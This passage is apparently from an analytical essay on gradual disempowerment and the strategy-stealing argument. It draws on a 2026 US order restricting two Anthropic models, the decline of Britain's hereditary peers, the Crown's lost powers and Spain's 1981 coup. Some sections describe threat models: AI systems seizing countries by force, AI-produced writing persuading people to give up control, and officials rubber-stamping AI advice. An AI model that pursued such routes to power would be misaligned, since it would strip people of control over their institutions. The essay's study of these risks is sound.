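Anthropic had some bargaining power. On 26 June a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign staff and Anthropic's own. Anthropic said the approved users included organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Both models returned to general use on 1 July, after the company agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, takes the reversal as a sign that the government could not easily sustain the ban while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. If so, the resources of Anthropic's competitors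 helped to end the ban. It is equally possible that the government wanted the safeguards all along. Either way, the models could return only on terms that officials accepted.

The government kept this power after the models returned. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the United States has enormous power to treat advanced AI as a national-security asset but no coherent law on when to use that power. The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for new models in August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in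 name only. A developer that wanted to copy whatever won approval for a competitor would have to guess at the rules.

### Who controls what compute does

The strongest defense of the importance of resources came from a commenter on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. He accepted that corruption and poor coordination waste resources and shift power, but he could not see why they would shift it away from humans altogether, so that neither people nor their chosen successors controlled how compute was used in the long run. He argued that shareholders and board members want to keep their power and will vote accordingly, which doesn't require them to cooperate for the common good. In his view, they can let AI run everything because "the question is who ultimately gets to spend the profits".

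A defender of the paper answered by describing a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which only the more powerful team survives the week. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible, while Team B asks for the same on the condition that its people remain in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive but its people to lose control.

The commenter asked why only one team could survive, and proposed a different model. Two AI companies, A and B, compete, and B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every position equally likely. A cares only that AI systems descended from its own have power, while B wants its people to control as many resources as possible. If B's AI is aligned, it can seek power just as A's does and let its owners decide later how to use the resources, so B has almost a 50% chance of winning. If alignment is still unsolved,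 B might spend a month on it and have a 50% chance of success. To win, B then has to start more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, and its alignment work has to succeed, so its chance falls to one in six. He regarded that loss as a failure of alignment, which is a different danger from gradual disempowerment.

To keep the model simple, he assumed that governments do nothing, which leaves out interventions like the June order. If a government halted all of B's work for nineteen days, B's chance of winning would fall from 50% to about 40%, even if B had an aligned AI and the same resources as A. The June order probably had a smaller effect on Anthropic, because it restricted access to two models and did not shut down the company's research.

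Still, neither event refutes the reply as the commenter stated it, because both transferred control from one group of people to another. Export controls moved compute from people in China to people elsewhere, and the June order moved the decision about who could use Fable 5 from Anthropic's managers to officials in Washington. The order is some evidence for the reply, since one letter was enough to take two of the world's most capable AI systems out of use.

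Owning compute is not the same as controlling what it does. If "control" means having the final say, then whoever controls all compute will decide a great deal about the future, almost by definition. But people could own 99% of the chips without having the final say, just as Anthropic owned its models in June without having it. The claim that control of compute decides the future therefore also depends on who holds the offices that can overrule owners, and on whether those people still make the decisions.

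Kulveit, one of the paper's authors, doubts they will. He thinks the person nominally in charge of a state or a large company often serves it more than controls it. If government AI systems are aligned to the state as a whole, he expects officials to end up approving whatever the systems recommend. If the systems are aligned to one person, such as a president, the result is a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to resist. Tom Davidson, a researcher who is less worried about gradual disempowerment, asks why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Lutnick's letter is not enough to settle the disagreement, because although it shows that an official can overrule an owner, it would have had the same legal force if an AI had drafted it and the secretary had signed it without understanding it.

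In the distant future, the resource at issue in the strategy-stealing argument is the matter in planets and stars, which capable machines could turn into energy, computers or anything else. Export controls are a poor guide to that period because an official on Earth could do little about a probe that left a century earlier. They are more relevant to the years before it, when governments can still decide who may build and launch the probes.

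### Property when wages are gone

Davidson expects people to keep their wealth by having AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest other people's money now. Kulveit replies that property rights look very stable to people in the United States or Britain only because the state enforces them. He argues that people would depend on the state more if they lived on capital or on taxes collected from AI companies.

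Davidson asked why the dependence would grow, since property already rests entirely on enforcement. He agreed that it would for people living on taxes, but expected many others to own capital. Another commenter answered on Kulveit's behalf that wages limit the damage from a theft, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner may starve without his pension.

This answer shows that people would have more to lose from confiscation, but not that confiscation would become more likely, so Davidson's objection about the risk still stands. A worker who saves $5,000 a year can replace a lost $100,000 in twenty years, even without interest. Someone who has no wages and loses everything has nothing to invest, so copying the best investor in the world will not help. Owners could reduce the danger by spreading their capital across several countries, unless those countries'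 governments all turned against them at once.

People without wages would also have to compete with AI companies to buy food, energy and land. One participant in the paper's comments argued that AI could do far more valuable work with the energy and land a person needs. The commenter who had stressed control of compute replied that feeding everyone costs only about 1% of the world's economic output, and that this share would fall as AI grew the economy. The first participant thought this a low bar, because living as comfortably as people do today takes nearly all of present output. A growing economy could pay for that too, provided people kept a large enough claim on it.

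Many people may never acquire such a claim in the fastest-growing companies. The commenter who answered for Kulveit pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice. He attributed this mostly to the unintended effects of consumer protection and of rules that discourage companies from listing their shares. Others objected that these laws give AI systems no advantage over people, because they restrict AI systems at least as much. One participant concluded that the laws favour people who are allowed to invest over everyone else.

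## Land and the British landowning class

Before industrialisation, land was the main form of capital in Britain, and the families who owned most of it also ran the country. Many of their descendants are still rich, but the last peers with an inherited right to make laws lost it on 29 April 2026. This history bears on whether a group that keeps its resources also keeps its influence.

### What came with an estate

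A large estate brought in rent from tenant farmers, but the income was only part of its value. Landowners governed the countryside as justices of the peace, who tried minor crimes, set local taxes and supervised roads and poor relief. For most of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a man needed landed property to qualify for the post. Elected councils took over running the English counties only in 1889.

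Land also brought control of seats in the House of Commons. Many voters were tenants, and until 1872 they voted in public, so a landlord could see whether they had supported his candidate. Some boroughs had so few voters that a local landowner effectively chose the MP. The greatest landowners inherited seats in the House of Lords, which could veto any bill until 1911.

Money could buy these positions. A rich merchant could buy an estate that came with control of a borough, and hope for a peerage later. Politicians sometimes treated a parliamentary seat as ordinary property. When the union of Britain and Ireland abolished 84 Irish boroughs in 1801, the people who had controlled them received £15,000 for each. A man with enough money could therefore do much of what the landed families did in politics, and influence over Parliament came close to being a flexible resource.

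### How land lost its place

Economists estimate that around 1700, Britain's farmland was worth four to five years of national income, and its total wealth about seven. By 2010, total wealth was close to its old level relative to income, but farmland had become a negligible part of it, replaced by housing, offices, machines and patents. A family could have kept all its farmland over those three centuries and still lost nearly all of its share of the nation's wealth.

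Landowners' incomes held up longer than their share did, since farmland prices rose for most of the nineteenth century. Then cheap imports, such as American wheat and refrigerated food, undercut British farms. The historian F. M. L. Thompson found that some landowners' farm incomes fell by half in the fifteen or twenty years after 1878. By the early twentieth century, farmland prices had fallen by almost two-thirds. In the 1920s farmland yielded about 3% a year, compared with 7% or 8% for stocks and bonds. Many owners had already sold by then. One historian estimates that a quarter of the land in England changed hands between 1917 and 1921.

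Historians used to assume that the peers' fortunes had collapsed along with farming. Bond and Morton (2024), in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, checked this against probate records, which give the value of what people leave when they die, for 3,074 of the 4,014 hereditary peers who died in that period. Peers' average wealth began to fall only after the First World War and did not follow farmland prices. In most years the average peer was several times as rich as the average member of the richest 1% of Britons. Bond and Morton infer that many peers had moved money out of land before farm prices collapsed.

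The figures leave out land under a family settlement, a legal arrangement that kept an estate intact for the next heir. Most great families held their land this way, so the lack of a link with farmland prices is weaker evidence than it first appears. Still, rents from settled land passed into peers' personal wealth, so a long collapse in rents should have had some visible effect on that wealth.

Some of the richest peers had never depended on land. The earlier *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), by the same scholars, found that businessmen with new titles were much wealthier than the old landed peers. Their fortunes hid a decline in the older families' wealth between the wars. After 1885 a man no longer needed an estate to become a peer, and the peerage stayed rich partly because prime ministers kept adding people who had made their money outside land.

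Taxes seem to have hurt the peers more than the farming slump did. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1920 and 80% by 1950. Average fortunes dropped by nearly £10 million, in 2018 prices, among peers who inherited their titles after the 1920 increase. According to an article in The Conversation, peers' mean wealth fell from over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century to about £5 million later on. The share of the country's wealth owned by the richest 1% of Britons also fell, from about 70% at the end of the nineteenth century to less than 20% in the early 1980s.

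### Beren's argument

In a 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge used the aristocracy as a warning to people who expect humans to stay in charge of an AI economy because they will own the capital. These people imagine humanity as a class of rentiers, living on income from property while AI does the work. Millidge pointed out that landed aristocrats were in much the same position just before industrialisation. They owned most of the capital and dominated politics, and the new industries needed huge investment. Within one or two hundred years, the aristocrats were a minor force.

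Beren thinks this happened partly because the form of capital changed. Factories, canals and railways were riskier than farmland, but they could earn far more and grow much faster, so industrialists who started with little overtook wealthy landowning families. He expects AI to create new forms of capital as well, perhaps some that nobody can yet predict. Owning most of today's capital would not guarantee owning most of the new capital, and might even make that harder, because switching is costly.

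Some of the land's value also went to newcomers instead of the old owners. Suppose a field yields £100 a year beyond what the farmer needs to live on. The landlord knows this from long experience and sets the rent close to £100. An industrialist then asks to rent the field for a mill that will earn £1,000. The landlord knows little about mills and must compete with other landlords, so he accepts £150, and the industrialist keeps £850 to invest in the next mill. Beren argues that the landlords would have had this problem even if they had acted together, because the industrialist would still have known more about what the site could earn.

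Beren adds that even small losses compound. If the old owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have half of it left after 69 rounds. He suspects that old owners usually capture less than half of the value in a growing economy. If they lost half of their share in each round, they would have less than 1% of it left after seven rounds.

This calculation exaggerates the effect of small leaks, because newcomers take a share only of new value, not of the existing stock. Suppose the economy doubles in each round and the old owners lose 1% of the gains on their own capital. Their share of the economy would halve after about 138 doublings, when the economy would be more than 10⁴¹ times its original size. If they lose half of the gains, ten doublings reduce their share to about 6% of its original level. Beren's conclusion therefore depends on the leak being large and on newcomers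 not losing value to the old owners at a similar rate.

His last mechanism is that investors who spread their money across many companies know little about any of them, so managers make most of the decisions. He expects this to get worse when AI systems run companies that are faster and harder to understand than today's. Humans might then lose practical control well before they lose ownership.

Beren thinks humans could become much richer even as their share of the economy shrank towards zero. He notes that a modestly rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago.

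### The trouble with owning a slice of everything

Under the index-fund version of the strategy-stealing argument, an aristocrat should have sold his estate and bought a small share of every new business. Beren replies that nobody could have bought such a portfolio. Most of the growth went to new firms, many of which began with a small loan and expanded using their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to invest. Modern index funds have a similar gap because they mostly hold large, publicly listed companies. Even a venture capital fund can't invest in every start-up in Silicon Valley.

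Legal barriers to investing in leading AI companies, raised in the debate over gradual disempowerment, used to widen this gap. Of the three companies named in that debate, only OpenAI is still closed to most people. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion in the largest share offering in history, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the shares for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026).

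OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the autumn of 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By December the company had moved its listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

The public listings weaken the legal objection, but they came late. Private investors had already valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), so founders, employees and large investors had captured almost a trillion dollars of growth before most people could buy a share. The offer price of $83 implied a value of more than $1.4 trillion, and shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading.

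British savers could invest in Anthropic indirectly before it went public. MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process* (2026) lists five investment trusts, which are publicly traded funds that anyone can buy, that had money in the company by then. But Anthropic made up at most 7.5% of any of them, so £1,000 in the most exposed trust bought £75 of Anthropic.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that if only large investors could buy into private companies, a state fund might be an efficient way for citizens to manage their wealth together. They distinguish between receiving income from capital and controlling it. Someone who gets a cash payment from the state can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who regulate those companies. Someone who owns voting shares can also vote on how the company is run. A state fund falls between the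 two, because officials cast the shareholder votes on citizens' behalf. It could give everyone a share of the growth, but citizens' influence over the companies would depend on their influence over the state.

### The heirs who stayed rich

A commenter on Beren's essay objected that the heirs of European nobility are still very rich on average, so the example supports the opposite conclusion. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. French royalty, the Ottoman caliphs and the Qing dynasty all lost their positions, and revolutions and land reform ruined many landed families elsewhere. The British peerage was also a tiny part of Europe's landowning class. England and Scotland had only 322 peers between them when they united in 1707, while Europe as a whole had perhaps three or four million nobles later in the century.

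For British peers, though, the objection is largely right. Bond and Morton's *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* finds that the median peer died a millionaire in 2018 prices in every decade studied, and that even the poorest tenth left more than a trivial sum. Peers' fortunes began to recover in the 1980s and by the end of the period had returned to Victorian levels in real terms, but not relative to the size of the economy.

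That last difference matters because the strategy-stealing argument is that people can keep a constant share. A family with £10 million in 1880 and £10 million in 2018, adjusted for inflation, can live as comfortably as before, but if the economy has grown tenfold, the family has only a tenth of its former share. The heirs' wealth is good evidence against the fear that owners will end up destitute, but it doesn't show that they can keep pace with a growing economy.

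The British case also shows that wealth can outlast political influence, which may be partly due to how the peers protected their wealth. Thompson suspected that aristocrats began moving into stocks and shares in the 1880s, which meant giving up the authority that came with land in return for private wealth. A landlord who sold his farms and bought railway shares probably improved his income, but he lost the tenants who had deferred to him, and his shares gave him no influence over how the railway's passengers voted.

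Each sale could make sense for the family while weakening landowners as a group. Another commenter on Beren's essay made the related point that aristocrats were individuals, many of whom gained personally from industrial change, and that they had no single interest in keeping other people out of power. Families could copy the industrialists' investments quite successfully, but the new assets did not give them their old political position.

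Some influence must have survived the sales. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* suggests that great wealth and inherited status probably helped peers remain influential even as they lost direct control. Such influence is hard to measure and much less secure than a veto.

### If the industrialists had been loyal

In a different reply, one commenter accepted Beren's history but denied that it applies to aligned AI. The commenter imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats held X% of the capital, and X% of the industrialists and workers were fully devoted to making them richer and more powerful. The commenter thought humans with aligned AI would be in a similar position and would probably keep most of the capital if there was no violence.

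This reply deals well with the economic mechanisms. Loyal industrialists would have told the aristocrats when to move from farmland to factories and what a mill site was worth, and would have founded about X% of the new companies on their behalf, including companies closed to outside investors. Value would still have moved from old businesses to new ones, but much of it would have gone to people who worked for the old owners. Managers would have run companies as their owners wanted. Beren's aristocrats declined because the people with the new skills worked for themselves, whereas aligned AI would by definition work for its owner.

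The reply does much less to explain how the aristocrats would have kept their seats and their control over laws. With 30% of the capital, they could have earned 30% of the profits, since profits can be divided in proportion to capital, but with 30% of the votes they would have lost any straight vote between two sides. Loyal workers would have kept them in power only if those workers could vote and made up a majority.

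AI systems cannot vote. They might change how people vote by advising their owners, writing speeches and earning money for campaigns, but an owner with a thousand loyal AI systems would still cast only one ballot. A law passed against that owner's wishes would apply to all of those systems.

### The House of Lords loses its veto

Beren expects humans to hold political power longer than economic power, partly because states may keep redistributing wealth to people who no longer work. The British peers, by contrast, lost political power first. They gave up their veto in 1911, while they were still among the richest people in the country, and their wealth began its long decline about a decade later.

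The conflict began in 1909, when the Lords rejected a budget that included new taxes on land. The Liberal government stayed in office after two general elections in 1910 and introduced a bill to end the Lords' veto. Its prime minister, H. H. Asquith, then revealed that the king had agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the bill's opponents. The Lords gave way in August 1911 and passed the bill by 131 votes to 114.

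Under the Parliament Act 1911, the Lords could delay a bill about taxes or spending for only a month and most other bills for about two years. A further Act in 1949 cut the longer delay to about one year.

The peers' wealth was little use to them in this fight. A duke with 100,000 acres had one vote in the Lords, the same as a peer with no land, and both votes would have counted for much less in a chamber with hundreds of new members. To copy the Liberals' strategy, landowners would have had to win a majority in the Commons, which was elected mostly by people who were neither landowners nor dependent on them.

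They could still take part in that contest, and some did very well. The Earl of Home became prime minister as late as 1963, but he gave up his peerage to do it, because by then a prime minister was expected to sit in the Commons.

Losing the veto also made the peers' wealth less secure. When the Commons doubled the top rate of inheritance tax after the First World War, the Lords could no longer block the increase. The 1911 Act was not the only cause, since many countries raised taxes on the rich after the war, and the Lords had let the 1894 tax through while they still had a veto. But from 1911 onwards, the peers had to persuade other people in order to protect their fortunes from taxation.

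### What the last hereditary peers received

Hereditary peers kept their seats for most of another century. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most of them, but a compromise allowed up to 92 to stay. When one of the 92 died or retired, a by-election filled the seat, and usually only the other hereditary peers of the same party could vote. A Liberal Democrat by-election in 2016 had seven candidates and three voters.

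The UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026) ended the arrangement by deleting the section of the 1999 Act that had allowed it. The law took effect at the end of the parliamentary session on 29 April and provides no compensation for the lost seats. On 10 March, when the bill completed its final stages, 85 hereditary peers were still sitting, according to the House of Lords Library. Of these, 44 were Conservatives, 31 were crossbenchers, who belong to no party, and four were Labour.

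Twenty-nine of the 85 received life peerages, which let them return to the Lords or stay there. The government announced three in December 2025 and the other 26 in May 2026. Fifteen went to Conservatives, ten to crossbenchers, and two each to Labour and the Liberal Democrats.

The Leader of the Lords, Baroness Smith, gave experience as the reason. She accepted the Conservatives' argument that their party relied heavily on hereditary peers as frontbench spokesmen and committee members, and said the crossbenchers had argued something similar. But she also said ministers had reached this position in talks with the opposition about completing the bill's passage. *Hereditary peers have left the Lords for the last time* (Cowan 2026), an article for the Electoral Reform Society, a campaign group, describes the deal as a compromise needed to complete the reform.

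The opposition had some bargaining power because the Lords, though unable to defeat the bill for good, could delay it and take up time that ministers wanted for other legislation. The bill had already been in Parliament for about eighteen months. Smith did not say that the peerages were offered in exchange for a quick passage, and her stated reason may have been sincere. If they were, some of the peers gained another office through their power to obstruct, but none gained money.

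A life peerage is also worth less to a family than a hereditary seat, because the holder cannot leave it to an heir. Buying or selling honours has been a crime since 1925. Departing peers could not claim a place by owning more land or having served longer. The government allotted some peerages to the Conservatives, and the party chose whom to nominate, subject to propriety checks. Money may still help people enter the Lords in other ways, and Cowan complains that party donors are among its members. But a donor has to persuade a party leader to nominate them and cannot buy a seat from its holder.

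In 1801 the owners of the Irish boroughs received money they could have invested in anything. The 56 peers who did not get life peerages in 2026 received neither a seat nor a payment. The Duke of Wellington was among those who returned with a life peerage, which gave him the additional title of Lord Wellington of Stratfield Saye, so his heir will inherit the dukedom but not the seat.

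## Legitimacy and the British Crown

In 2025 Jan Kulveit used the example of the British Crown to challenge Tom Davidson's view that people with formal authority over a state will keep control of it when AI does most of its work. In 1910 George V agreed to create enough peers to overrule the House of Lords. He had the legal power to do this, but the plan came from his prime minister, Asquith, and the king disliked it. Officials still collect taxes and Parliament still makes laws in the name of a monarch who directs neither.

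The British monarch has kept his legitimacy: people still accept his right to hold his position and sign official documents. But he cannot use that legitimacy to get his own way, as he could if it were a resource like money.

### Weber's three sources

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out their will despite resistance, whatever makes this possible. Authority is a narrower concept that requires people to obey a command because of who gave it. A big bank may be able to force smaller banks into a cartel, but Weber didn't count this as authority unless it could also give them orders and expect them to obey, whatever the orders said.

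People obey rulers out of habit, affection or self-interest. Weber thought these motives, even together, were too unreliable to sustain a system of rule, so rulers also encourage the belief that they are entitled to obedience. He traced that belief to three sources.

The first source is tradition, which Weber called the authority of the "eternal yesterday" in his lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. People are loyal to whoever occupies the customary position, and custom also limits what that person may demand. The second is charisma, or devotion to an exceptional person such as a prophet or a war hero. It lasts only while followers believe in that person, and repeated failure can end it. In China, Weber wrote, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate. The third source is legal rules. People obey an official because she holds her office under the rules,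 and they obey her only on matters the office covers.

Most rulers draw their legitimacy from more than one source. The British monarch, for example, inherits the throne by tradition but also holds it under the Act of Settlement 1701.

On this account, legitimacy exists only in other people's attitudes and in what they do as a result. A king can lose all of it overnight without any change in himself or his possessions. Philosophers often use the word instead to ask whether a government deserves obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Locke based his answer on the consent of the governed, and Rousseau on the democratic justification of laws. Weber's sense is more useful for predicting who will get their way. But the political theorist David Beetham objected that belief alone isn't enough, and that people must be able to justify a ruler's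 power by standards they already hold.

It also matters who accepts a ruler. Weber observed that a ruler with helpless subjects and a loyal staff can stop pretending to his subjects that his rule is legitimate, but he still needs his staff to accept him.

### What the King holds and what he decides

The King's formal powers are enormous. According to the House of Commons Library's *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (2023), monarchs stopped using some of them personally much earlier than others.

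| Formal power | What happens now | Last personal use |
|---|---|---|
| Assenting to bills | The King assents to every bill that Parliament passes | Queen Anne refused a bill in 1708 |
| Dismissing a government | A prime minister who loses an election resigns | William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne in 1834 |
| Dissolving Parliament | The prime minister decides when to hold an election | William IV acted on his own initiative in 1835 |
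| Appointing the prime minister | The King appoints whoever can command a majority in the Commons | Elizabeth II chose the Earl of Home in 1963, after wide consultation in his party |

William IV tried to change the government by replacing Melbourne with Sir Robert Peel, but Peel could not win a majority in the election that followed, and Melbourne was back in office within months.

No statute transferred these decisions to ministers. They advised the king. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings explained that the king could refuse their advice only if he could find other ministers able to keep a majority in the Commons. In November 1910 George V apparently refused to call an election, then changed his mind when the Cabinet decided to resign.

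The gap between the Crown's formal authority and its control opened slowly. The Bill of Rights of 1689 stopped the monarch from raising taxes or suspending laws without Parliament. George I, who came to the throne in 1714 and spoke little English, stopped attending Cabinet meetings, and a prime minister came to lead them instead. After the reforms of 1832, governments depended more on voters than on royal favour. When George V considered refusing assent to Home Rule for Ireland, Asquith told him that more than seventy years of unbroken practice had established that the king must follow the advice of ministers who had the confidence of the Commons, whatever his own view.

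Taxation changed in a similar way. HM Revenue and Customs descends from organisations that collected customs duties for the king in the thirteenth century, when he had a large say in those duties and could spend the proceeds. In 2024–25 the department collected about £859 billion. The grant for the King's official duties that year was £86.3 million, equal to about 0.01% of that sum.

Constitutional lawyers disagree about whether the monarch still has any discretion. Blackburn (2023), in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State*, argued that the monarch's powers are automatic and that lawyers should stop calling them "reserve powers". In his view, even dismissing a prime minister who refused to leave office after losing an election would be a duty. He also argued that a democracy can justify a hereditary monarchy only if the monarch has no political power, and that a monarch who used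 the powers against a major party could be forced to abdicate or see the monarchy replaced by a republic.

In *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?*, Barber argues that constitutional monarchs keep real but limited discretion. If a prime minister advised the King to veto a bill that Parliament had passed, the King would have to choose, because lawyers disagree about whether he should follow the prime minister or Parliament. Barber adds that politicians may behave differently simply because the monarch might act.

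There is some evidence for this. The House of Commons Library records that George VI persuaded Clement Attlee in 1945 to make Ernest Bevin foreign secretary instead of Hugh Dalton. In 2022, when Boris Johnson might have called an election to avoid losing office, officials reportedly planned to tell him that the Queen "couldn't come to the phone". But in that plan, mostly other people were making use of the Crown's position.

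### From the Crown to AI-run states

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepted that humans might do almost none of a government's work or decision-making. He still expected the people with formal power over the state to keep it, so he was more worried about a few people gaining too much power than about everyone losing it. Kulveit asked why formal power should continue to give them real power, and pointed to how much happens in Britain in the King's name.

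He also used the tax authority to argue that if a future state taxed AI companies on behalf of its citizens, the citizens might have as little say over the money as the King has over customs duties.

Davidson quotes a passage from *Gradual Disempowerment* in which politicians ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Jennings's account of advice suggests how such politicians could end up like modern monarchs without any change in the law. A minister can reject an AI system's plan only if she can get a workable one from somewhere else, and otherwise she has to sign it.

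Much therefore depends on whether she can get advice elsewhere. Davidson expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers that tell them what is in their interests, and a minister who distrusted one system could consult another. George V could not do the same with his Cabinet, because no other Cabinet would have had a parliamentary majority.

The king's ministers also had the support of the Commons, so they could defy him and stay in office, but they could not obey him for long against its wishes. An aligned AI adviser would have no such backing and no wish to defy anyone it served. The British example supports Kulveit's claim that formal authority can last for centuries after control is lost. It is weaker evidence that officials would lose control to loyal assistants, because the king lost it to politicians who answered to the Commons. But if government AI were loyal to the institution and not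 to the person at its head, as Kulveit expects, its position would be much like that of those politicians.

### How kings lost their power

A commenter on Davidson's post rejected the comparison, arguing that kings did not lose power peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649. His son James II lost the throne in 1688, the American colonies broke away from George III, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. After that, British kings gave up their remaining powers when Parliament asked, and so kept their castle and their lives. The commenter thought the equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force while others surrendered, which is closer to a conventional AI takeover than to gradual disempowerment.

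The violence mattered, but this account overstates how much it explains. According to History Today's *The Execution of Charles I*, most of the men responsible for Charles's death were not republicans. They believed in a king with limited powers, but no member of the royal family was willing to replace Charles. Eleven years after the execution, Charles II was on the throne. In Scotland, a new statute gave him wide powers and removed limits that his father had conceded in 1640–41.

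The revolution of 1688 had more lasting effects because William and Mary accepted the crown on the understanding that they would not claim the powers of earlier Stuart kings. Monarchs could still choose ministers and influence foreign policy. These powers passed to the Cabinet over the next century and a half, and no British monarch was deposed in that time. This transfer is much like the gradual loss that Kulveit describes.

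In a University of Cambridge article, the criminologist Manuel Eisner suggests that killing monarchs lost its appeal in Europe as legislatures gained more control over how power changed hands. By 1649, executing Charles I took a trial and an elaborate legal case. Fear of revolution may still have influenced later kings, but it is hard to say how much, because a king who expects to lose may give way before anyone threatens him.

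Money was probably at least as important. After 1689 the king could not pay for a large army without taxes that Parliament had approved. In 1760 George III gave up the income from the Crown's lands in return for £800,000 a year. The Crown had lost most of its independent income well before it lost its last political powers, so it is a poor example of a group that kept its resources but lost its influence. The peers are a better example. Humans who still owned most of an AI economy would have much more to bargain with than George III did.

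In his interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud asked how a king who at first owned everything and had absolute power could become a figurehead. Another commenter thought few kings had ever started with that much power. Medieval kings claimed complete power, the commenter argued, but depended on rich landowners, who supported the crown because it could settle their disputes with relatively little bloodshed. The landowners could remove a king who became unpopular enough.

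The commenter who had stressed violence also suggested that persuasion played a part. Most people were commoners, so most of the best writers were too, and their writing convinced some kings and aristocrats that they should have less power. If AI systems produced most of the best writing, they might persuade humans to give up control in the same way.

The commenter thought, however, that the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire partly because nobody so witty took the aristocrats' side. AI could end that kind of shortage. If supporters of humans paid for only 1% of the AI systems producing content, those systems' content might still be about as engaging as the rest, and people might prefer its message. The commenter also hoped that Voltaire had succeeded partly because he was right, in which case AI writers might persuade people to give up power only when they should.

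British monarchs were hard to persuade that their power should be limited. George Buchanan, a Scottish scholar who argued that a people could remove a king who did not respect the law, tutored the future James I of England. But James grew up to believe in absolute royal power, as did Charles I. The revolutionaries in 1649 were more willing to accept the idea of limited monarchy.

Walter Bagehot, a banker's son, had more success with a later king, George V. In 1867 Bagehot wrote that a constitutional monarch had three rights: to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. George studied Bagehot's book with a tutor in the 1890s, before he became king. The monarchy had already lost most of its power by then, so the book probably did more to help him accept the loss than to cause it.

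### Spain in February 1981

On 23 February 1981, Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led about 200 civil guards into the lower house of the Spanish parliament and took the government and the deputies hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch sent tanks into the streets. Spain's 1978 constitution made King Juan Carlos supreme commander of the armed forces, but his official acts normally needed a minister's signature, and the ministers were hostages.

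The king and his staff spent the evening telephoning military commanders. Shortly after one in the morning he appeared on television in uniform and said that the Crown would not tolerate any attempt to interrupt the democratic process by force. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

King Juan Carlos had almost no troops of his own, so he depended on commanders to accept his orders. Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the general in charge of the Madrid region, reportedly said later that the dictator Francisco Franco had told him to obey his successor, and that he had stopped the coup because the king ordered him to. He reportedly added that he would have stormed parliament if the king had ordered that instead. He obeyed more because Franco had chosen Juan Carlos than because of the new constitution.

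Historians disagree about how much the broadcast mattered. Paul Preston, the king's biographer, gives him much of the credit for saving Spanish democracy. Others point out that the coup was already in trouble when he spoke. Most of the armoured division near Madrid had stayed in its barracks, and Tejero had fallen out with another plotter, General Alfonso Armada, who wanted a coalition government that included the left. Javier Cercas, in *The Anatomy of a Moment* (2009), credits Juan Carlos with stopping the coup but argues that the king's impatience with the prime minister in the preceding months had encouraged the plotters. Some writers accuse the king of supporting Armada's plan in advance, which he denies.

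The telephone calls may have mattered more than the broadcast, but both depended on the king's authority. The plotters evidently thought his authority was important, because they told other officers he was on their side. Commanders with tanks and soldiers were waiting to learn what he wanted, so his legitimacy could help decide the outcome even though he had little force of his own.

### Buying and selling legitimacy

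A rich group could not simply have bought the authority that Juan Carlos had that night. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperor's bodyguard, murdered Pertinax and offered the throne to the highest bidder. Didius Julianus won by promising each soldier 25,000 sesterces. Crowds in Rome jeered at him, generals in the provinces claimed the throne for themselves, and he was killed about nine weeks after taking power. In Beetham's terms, the payment did not justify his rule by any standard that other Romans already held.

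Money can buy a post that people already respect. British army officers could buy their commissions until 1871, and their soldiers obeyed them because law and custom allowed the sale. Money can also help rulers keep legitimacy they already have, and Weber noted that elected rulers and charismatic party leaders need material means. Over a few generations, money may even create legitimacy, since people may come to accept a family whose founder bought his title.

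Selling legitimacy is risky in a different way. If the King charged a fee for signing each bill, he might collect it once or twice, but Parliament would soon find a way to make laws without him. Charismatic leaders face a similar danger. Weber wrote that purely charismatic leaders refuse to use their gifts as a source of regular income, although he admitted that this was often more an ideal than a fact. Charismatic leaders have lived on donations, plunder and bribes.

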